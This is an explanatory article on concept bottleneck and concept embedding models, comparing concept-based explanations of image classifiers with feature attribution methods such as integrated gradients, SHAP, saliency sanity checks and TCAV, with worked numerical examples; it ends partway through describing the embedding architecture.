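# Concept embedding models: explaining neural network predictions through human-level concepts

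## What does it mean to explain a prediction through concepts?

A concept embedding model is a neural network that predicts properties people have names for, such as "striped breast" or "black wings", and then predicts a final label from what it has computed about those properties. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a new kind of concept bottleneck model. Concept bottleneck models are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how people can find out why a trained model gave a particular output. The embedding model is easiest to understand as a change to the plain bottleneck model, which has the same two steps but passes simpler information between them.

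An ordinary image classifier might label a photograph of a large black bird "raven" through millions of multiplications and additions, using weights fitted to example photographs. The intermediate numbers have no names, so a person can't tell from them why the label is "raven" and not "crow". A birdwatcher would explain that both species are black with black beaks, and that this bird is large. An explanation through concepts has the same form. It explains the network's prediction only if the network's values for "black" and "large" match those properties in the photograph and the network computes the label from those values. True statements about the bird that played no part in the calculation would describe the photograph without explaining the prediction.

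A concept, in this literature, is a human-named property of an input, usually with the label 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each training photograph $x$ comes with a list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ of such labels and with the name of its species, $y$. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a chain of two functions. The concept encoder $g$ maps the photograph to predicted concepts $\hat c = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ maps the predicted concepts to a predicted label:

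$$\hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

The design is called a "bottleneck" because only $k$ numbers pass from $g$ to $f$. The label depends only on these concept values, so two photographs with identical predicted concepts receive the same label, however much their backgrounds differ. The design does not guarantee that the values match the bird, so researchers measure concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that $g$ predicts correctly. Task accuracy is the corresponding share for the final labels. The explanation also stops at the concepts, since $g$ is usually a deep network and the design doesn't show users why it gave one bird a high value for "large" and another a low one.

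### From attribute recognition to concept bottlenecks

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, trace the idea, which is older than its name, to attribute-based methods that computer vision researchers published in 2009. In one of these, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) tested whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "smiling" or "wearing hat", which reduced each face to 65 scores, and a final classifier compared the two sets of scores. On a standard benchmark of faces, this cut the error rate by 23.92% relative to the best earlier method. Labelling was the bottleneck, because each trait needed at least 1,000 example images, and the group spent a month and almost 5,000 dollars on crowdworkers to collect some 125,000 confirmed labels.

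In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training images. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes to describe each kind. After learning to detect the attributes on some animals, a system can match a new photograph to the attribute description of an animal it has never been trained on.

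Networks trained end to end, from pixels to labels, soon overtook such systems in accuracy, and many researchers came to believe that readable intermediate steps made models less accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) challenged that view in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave the two-step design its present name. Their method converts any end-to-end network by resizing one layer to $k$ units, one for each concept, and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. People have to supply concept labels only for the training images, because the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

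### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting $f$ and $g$, all of which minimize losses during training. $L_Y$ measures how far a predicted label is from the true one, and $L_C$ does the same for a concept. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer.

Independent training fits each part separately, and both on true labels:

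$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the training images and $j$ over the concepts. The label predictor learns what "black" and "large" imply from annotations that are always correct by definition, and in use it has to work with the encoder's fallible estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the price of the scheme, whose advantage is that it ties the concepts most closely to their human meaning.

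Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the encoder's output:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $f$ can adapt to the encoder's weaknesses. If the encoder often misses striped breasts, $f$ can put less weight on that concept.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

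The parameter $\lambda > 0$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as $\lambda$ grows to infinity, it approaches the sequential model. Joint training tends to raise task accuracy because the label loss also trains the encoder. It also makes leakage more likely, meaning that a concept's value carries information beyond the true concept label.

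The values that cross the bottleneck also differ between models. An encoder's raw output for a concept is a logit, a number $\ell$ of any size that is positive when the concept is more likely present than absent. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9. Some models pass the logits themselves to the label predictor. Others pass soft concepts, which are the probabilities, or hard concepts, which are the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. The definition has barely changed since 2020. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still starts from one logit per concept and uses the name "hard CBM" only for models that pass on zeros and ones. Which values a model passes can affect its accuracy. When Koh and colleagues switched their joint bird model from logits to probabilities, its task error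 rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, possibly because the sigmoid flattens large values, which makes training harder.

### One prediction worked by hand

Suppose a small model has three soft concepts and a linear label predictor, which multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight, adds the results and adds a constant. The score for "raven" is

$$s = 1 \cdot \hat c_{\text{black wings}} + 1 \cdot \hat c_{\text{black beak}} + 4 \cdot \hat c_{\text{large}} - 4,$$

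and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of "raven" against every other species. The weights are invented for the example. For one photograph the encoder outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution with "large" set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black beak | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Large | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Constant | | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
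| Score $s$ | | | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| Probability of "raven" | | | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The model rejects "raven" because the low value for "large" keeps the score below zero, even though the bird's colour contributes in favour. A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is large replaces 0.3 with 1. The score rises by the weight times the change, $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, and the probability of "raven" rises from 0.25 to 0.85. Replacing a predicted concept with a value supplied by a person, written $\hat c_i := c_i$, and then recomputing the label is called a concept intervention. It doesn't change the model's weights.

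With hard concepts, the same photograph would enter the formula as 1, 1 and 0, giving a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. The correction would raise the probability to 0.88. Logits make interventions more awkward, because complete certainty corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data to mark the concept as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

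An intervention can also test how the model uses a concept. A radiologist might lower the value for "narrow joint space" on a knee x-ray to see whether the model would still predict severe arthritis. The result describes the model's behavior but doesn't show what would happen in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis because the two can occur together, even though causing swelling in someone's knee would not give them arthritis.

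### The bird photographs and the first results

Most experiments on these models use the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and had crowdworkers check and annotate them. The dataset has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, including 15 attributes for belly colour. Identifying the species is hard because some pairs, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers. The 2011 baseline named the right species for 10.3% of the uncropped photographs, and a second baseline that was given the true position of each body part reached 17.3%. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have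 been trained on some of the test photographs.

The raw attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker without special knowledge of birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call the same colour rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs carry the label "black wings", every crow in the training data gets it. They then dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left the 112 concepts that later work generally uses. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes these concepts as class-level, meaning that all training images of a species share one concept list, with a property such as wing colour split into separate concepts for red, brown and so on. The vote makes the labels consistent but leaves some wrong for individual images, because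 males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and a wing may be hidden.

In the second task of the 2020 experiments, models predicted the severity of osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. They did so through ten concepts that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Each x-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different labels. Koh and colleagues measured error on this task as root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

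| Model | X-ray grading error | Bird task accuracy | Bird concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7% (recovered afterwards) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points under joint training and nearly seven under sequential training. The last column makes all the models look better than they are, because only about one concept label in ten is positive and a program that always answered "absent" would score around 90%. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, separates the models better and shows that concepts are hard to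 recover from a network that was not trained on them. The bottleneck models score 0.92, while a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover the concepts from the inner values of the finished ordinary network, scores 0.77.

Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the concepts alongside the label, as a side task. It classified birds more accurately than the other models, at 83.8%, but its label does not depend on its concept predictions, so changing one of them does not change the label.

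In the bottleneck models, setting two of the ten x-ray concepts to their true values reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A computer supplied these corrections from the recorded labels in place of an expert, so the result measures the benefit of accurate corrections, not how often real radiologists would make them. The independent model did slightly worse than the others on x-rays without corrections but best once all concepts were corrected, as expected, because its label predictor was trained on true concept labels. However, a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01 became slightly less accurate when given true concepts, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

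In a last experiment, Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect a model against misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out and pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. On the shuffled scenes, the ordinary network was 37.3% accurate and the joint CBM was 51.8% accurate. Several species share each concept, so "black wings" was not tied to a single background as each species was. The advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use, and Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to provide it.

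### When the concepts do not suffice

The discussion so far assumes that the concepts contain all the information needed to predict the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the counterexample of an animal classifier that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for "scales". Suppose its only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail". A lizard and a salamander then have the same concept labels, so no label predictor can use the true labels to tell the reptile from the amphibian, however well the encoder works.

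Such a concept set is incomplete. The formal definition uses mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The conditional form $I(Y;X \mid C)$ measures how much the input $X$ still reveals about the label $Y$ once all the true concept labels $C$ are known. A concept set is complete when this is close to zero and incomplete when it is clearly above zero. If the classifier sees only lizards and salamanders, in equal numbers, the two concepts leave a 50% chance of each, which is one bit of uncertainty. The photograph removes that uncertainty, so $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is one bit. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the notion of completeness to score how well the values of a set of concepts recover the predictions of an already trained network.

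Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. CUB, with its 112 concepts, is an exception, though a partly artificial one, because the majority vote gives every species a fixed list of concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat these lists as sufficient to identify the species perfectly. They and others keep only 22 of the concepts to study what happens when the set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga found that an independent CBM reached a task accuracy of only 47.6% on this reduced version but still predicted the 22 concepts well, so most of the lost accuracy is due to the missing concepts.

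An obvious remedy is a hybrid CBM, which adds $\gamma$ extra units to the bottleneck that are not tied to any concept, so that $k + \gamma$ numbers reach the label predictor. The extra units are meant to pick up whatever the named concepts lack. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tried this on artificial data in which the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent properties were present. They supplied labels for two of the properties and left one free unit for the third. In repeated runs, the free unit did not consistently learn the missing property. It scored 0.4 on average at detecting that property, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. At times it held information about the two named properties instead. If such a unit were decisive for a prediction, a user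 could not name what it represented.

Interventions also become less effective. Koh and colleagues had foreseen that any direct channel from input to label may carry its own version of a concept, which correcting the named unit doesn't change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed this for hybrid CBMs in 2022. The hybrids matched or beat networks without concepts in task accuracy, but correcting their concepts changed that accuracy very little. The problem is partly due to training. In 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong labels after all concepts have been corrected, and a hybrid with 500 free units then reached 73.3% on the 22-concept bird task and responded to corrections. The 2022 solution was a different architecture, the concept embedding model, which keeps the additional capacity but assigns all of it to the named concepts. Each concept becomes a mixture of two learned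 vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent".

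## How do concept explanations compare with feature-level explanations?

A concept embedding model, like any bottleneck model, needs a list of concepts before training begins. Researchers usually explain networks that have no concepts by feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. An input feature is a raw element of the input, such as a pixel or a column in a table of patient records. For a photograph, the scores form an image called a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores.

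### How attribution methods assign scores

The simplest method uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S$ for a class:

$$S(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

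Each entry of the gradient $w$ is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes, and its size is the pixel's saliency. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues used such maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on the names of objects. Their method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had more detailed training data.

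Gradients can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\, 0)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency assigns no importance to the only input, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

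$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

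Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. They argued that only integrated gradients satisfies their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from different sets of axioms. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), a curved path from baseline to input satisfies the same axioms as the straight path that integrated gradients uses, except possibly symmetry, which requires two inputs with identical roles and values to receive identical scores.

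SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. Let $F$ now be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect on average when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

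$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. $\phi_i$ is therefore the average change over all orderings. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, too many to compute for an image, so Lundberg and Lee developed approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

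Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule both divide the whole output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

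### One prediction explained both ways

An example image has only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 for black to 1 for white. A stripe detector computes $s = x_1 - x_2$, which is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark. The model's score for "zebra" is $3s - 1$. For the image (0.9, 0.1), the stripe value is 0.8 and the score is 1.4. For a black image, the score is −1.

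| Explanation | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −3 | none |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Concept account | "stripe 0.8" | (same concept) | 2.4 |

Against the black baseline, the first pixel contributes $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ and the second contributes $-3 \times 0.1 = -0.3$. These add up to 2.4, the difference between the image's score of 1.4 and the baseline's score of −1. SHAP gives the same contributions if both pixels have an average brightness of zero in the data, because for a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The concept explanation is "stripe 0.8, contributes 2.4", since the model multiplies the stripe value by 3 when computing the score.

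The grey baseline also yields a total of 2.4, but the second pixel now counts in favour of "zebra", since it is darker than grey and a stripe needs a dark pixel next to a bright one. The pixel scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline, which the model doesn't determine. The concept explanation is the same for both baselines because neither contains a stripe. However, it doesn't distinguish this image from (0.8, 0), which has the same stripe value but pixel scores of 2.4 and 0 against black. Attribution shows where the evidence is in the image, but no pixel score expresses the contrast between the two pixels, which is what "stripe" refers to.

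### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

Saliency maps often look convincing because their bright pixels lie on the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, produces similar pictures. They therefore compared the map from a trained network with the map from a network whose learned information they had destroyed. A method that gives the same map for both can't be explaining what the network learned.

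For the parameter test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer to the input. For the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They argued that if a map of a CT scan stays the same after the diagnoses are randomly reassigned, it explains nothing about the relationship between scan and diagnosis. They ran the parameter test on a large ImageNet classifier, and both tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

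Randomizing the network's layers substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores was similar. When the comparison included the signs of the scores, the similarity fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, which leaves the input image visible in the map.

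Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned whether failing the test proves a method useless. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond mostly to it, and similar maps from the trained and random networks may both be right. They removed this ambiguity by designing tasks with a known correct map. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the one from a fixed group of five classes. In their examples, gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed. They still accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubted that the test is strict enough to rank methods.

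Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomization test with one that blurs regions of an image in order of their scores and measures the effect on the prediction. In the blurring test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Binder and colleagues traced the conflict partly to noise. The randomization test rewards change, so a map of pure random noise scores very well because it has nothing in common with any other map. The test also leaves the lower layers intact while it randomizes the upper ones. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomization. They also cite a finding that integrated gradients passes the randomization test when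 the signs are kept, which fits the signed comparison from 2018.

Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each image patch contributes. The maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Given the objections raised in 2022, the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* relies on axioms and on measures of faithfulness, which generally test how much a prediction changes when high-scoring features are changed. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that removing pixels may lower the prediction score simply because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training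 data. Researchers also have no correct map for an ordinary photograph to compare the results with.

### Testing a named concept in a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that falls between pixel scores and bottleneck models. TCAV tests a named concept in a network that was trained without that concept. The user collects example photographs of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations (internal values) at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

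For an image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ at that layer, the sensitivity of the class score $h$ to the concept is the directional derivative

$$D(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a little in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $D(x)$ is positive. Any pile of photographs yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random photographs and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

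In the two-pixel model, suppose the layer is the pixels themselves and the classifier finds the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The gradient is $(3, -3)$ for every image, so $D(x)$ is always about 4.2 and the TCAV score is 1. These results correctly show that stripes raise the "zebra" score, but they don't show how striped a particular image is or that stripes contributed 2.4 to its score.

In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine". They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although gender was not among the networks' labels. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered for "dumbbell". In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, one sign of moderate disease had a fairly high score for the mild grade, and the model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.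 The doctor they consulted said she would like to make the model give that sign less weight, but TCAV cannot do this.

Kim and colleagues also tested concept and feature-level explanations against a known answer. They trained networks on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions written into the image, and replaced a varying share of the captions with random words. They then tested the networks on images without captions to measure how much each had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed this measure, but people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

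### What each kind of explanation offers

| | Feature attribution | TCAV | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Pixel or table column | Direction in a layer's activations | Predicted concept value |
| Vocabulary | The input's own elements | The user's choice, after training | The designer's choice, before training |
| Extra labels | None | Example images for each concept | Concept labels for the training data |
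| Scope | One prediction | All images of a class | One prediction |
| Link to the computation | Scores calculated from the finished model | Sensitivity to a direction | Label calculated from concept values |
| Possible action | Change the input or retrain | Retrain | Correct a concept and recompute the label |

Concept explanations and feature-level explanations use different vocabularies, so they can help answer different questions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the examples of whether "glass" or "paper" mattered to a prediction, and which mattered more. A pixel map can highlight a bottle, but a person has to decide whether its material, colour or shape was the reason for the prediction. A bottleneck model can show whether "glass" mattered only if someone included that concept before training.

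The plain bottleneck model's explanation is more faithful for the second of its two steps, because with a linear label predictor the concept values and weights are the calculation itself. Integrated gradients also uses the model's true function, but it reduces a calculation with many interactions to one number per pixel, and many different sets of numbers have the same total. A concept embedding model loses part of the bottleneck's advantage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose explaining its predictions with its list of concept probabilities, but the label predictor receives vectors that can hold more information than those probabilities.

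A person can also set concept values directly. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a radiologist who already knows that an x-ray shows bone spurs and enters this as a hint before the model makes its prediction. Editing pixels would be a poor way to give the model this information. Someone reading a saliency map can usually only distrust the prediction or report the problem to a developer.

For developers, attribution has some advantages over concept bottlenecks. It needs no concept labels, and the gradient methods work on any differentiable model without retraining. It can also reveal a cause that nobody thought to define as a concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* cites a classifier of huskies and wolves that had learned to rely on snow in the background, because snow was common in the training photographs of only one of the two animals. If a bottleneck model for the same task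 had only concepts such as "pointed ears", its explanation could not include snow, even if snow had affected the value for "pointed ears".

### From pixels to concepts

The two-pixel example gave a formula for the stripe value. A real concept encoder has no such readable formula, so a value like "stripe 0.8" is unexplained. Attribution can help, because a researcher can apply it to the concept's score instead of the class score to examine which pixels the concept's score depends on.

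In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used feature-level maps to examine the concept predictions of models trained on the CUB bird photographs. They chose training images on which both a joint and an independent model predicted the concept correctly, and drew maps with integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The independent model's encoder learns from concept labels alone, so training to predict the species can't be the only cause of this mismatch.

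The maps are weak evidence by themselves, given the doubts about saliency methods. Margeloiu and colleagues wrote that existing methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks, but they also had evidence that doesn't depend on maps. When they reduced the joint x-ray model to one concept at a time, its error was between 0.44 and 0.50, while a predictor that received the true value of the same concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The model's single concept value must have carried information beyond the concept, which is a case of leakage.

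A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found the same mismatch between highlighted regions and bird parts. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one joint model produced similar maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill. The encoder could apparently predict the bill's length without detecting the bill.

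A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the concept value changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it. For tail colour, this would be the pixels of the tail. An encoder respects locality if changes outside the region do not change its prediction.

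Raman and colleagues began with artificial images of squares and triangles at fixed positions, where the shape in one position gave no information about the others. All the encoders reached perfect accuracy. An algorithm then searched for changes outside a concept's region that would alter the concept's predicted value as much as possible. On average it shifted the value by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by over 0.9 in encoders with seven layers. Such searches can produce images unlike any real input, but large shifts remained possible even when the researchers penalised large changes to the image. The encoders depended on irrelevant pixels even though the training data contained no correlations that would make those pixels useful.

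For real photographs, they used a milder change, blacking out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept. Besides CUB, they used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table gives the average change in the predicted concept value.

| Data and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
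| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part made hardly more difference than covering another part. With the tail hidden, the plain model still predicted the tail's colour, presumably from the head and body. Raman and colleagues recommend embedding models as a partial remedy. On the artificial images, the worst-case shift fell from 1.0 for a plain seven-layer CBM to 0.72, but the masking results were less encouraging. On the photographs, the embedding model's concept values changed less whichever region was covered, so they were more stable but no more closely linked to the right part of the image. On the artificial images, the link weakened: covering the right shape changed the embedding model's values by 0.380 and covering a wrong one changed them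 by 0.355, compared with 0.500 and 0.052 for the plain model.

The training labels explain part of this behaviour. Because the labels are assigned by majority vote within each species, a CUB photograph has a label for tail colour even if a branch hides the tail. An encoder can only get that label right by inferring it from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues also prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, an encoder can predict one of them with low error from the others alone. In line with this, they found that encoders separated concepts better when the training data contained more combinations of them.

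Even when concept accuracy is high, a value such as "white tail: 0.9" could mean either that the tail in the photograph is white or that the bird looks like a kind that usually has a white tail. The label predictor uses the value in both cases, so the step from concepts to label still holds. But for an unusual bird, such as one with a discoloured tail, the explanation could attribute a property to the bird that it doesn't have in the photograph.

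### Labelled concepts and the features of sparse autoencoders

The word "feature" has another meaning in research on large language models, where it often refers to a pattern that a sparse autoencoder has found inside a trained network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. It is trained without concept labels, and researchers name each unit afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the name is a hypothesis about what the unit represents. In a bottleneck model, the names and labels come first, so researchers can measure how well each concept prediction matches its name. A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody thought of, and it can be added to a finished network. But its units played no part in computing the original network's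 output, while a bottleneck model computes its final prediction from its concept representations.

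## How does a concept embedding model work?

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by an embedding, a vector of $m$ numbers that the network computes from the input, whereas a plain concept bottleneck model uses a single number. The extra numbers can encode details that the named concepts leave out, such as the scales that distinguish a lizard from a salamander. But a longer representation is harder to correct. A birdwatcher who knows that a bird is large can replace a probability of 0.3 with 1, but cannot know what 16 learned numbers should be. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore designed the network to compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", so that a person only has to choose between them.

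### From the photograph to the probabilities

First, an image network $\psi$ converts the photograph $x$ into a latent code $h = \psi(x)$, which is a list of numbers. The network computes this code once per photograph, and all the concepts share it. For the CUB bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a pretrained image classifier called ResNet-34 and resized its last layer to output $m$ numbers.

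Two small layers for each concept $i$ then turn the code into vectors:

$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+ = a(W_i^+ h + b_i^+), \qquad \hat{\mathbf c}_i^- = a(W_i^- h + b_i^-).$$

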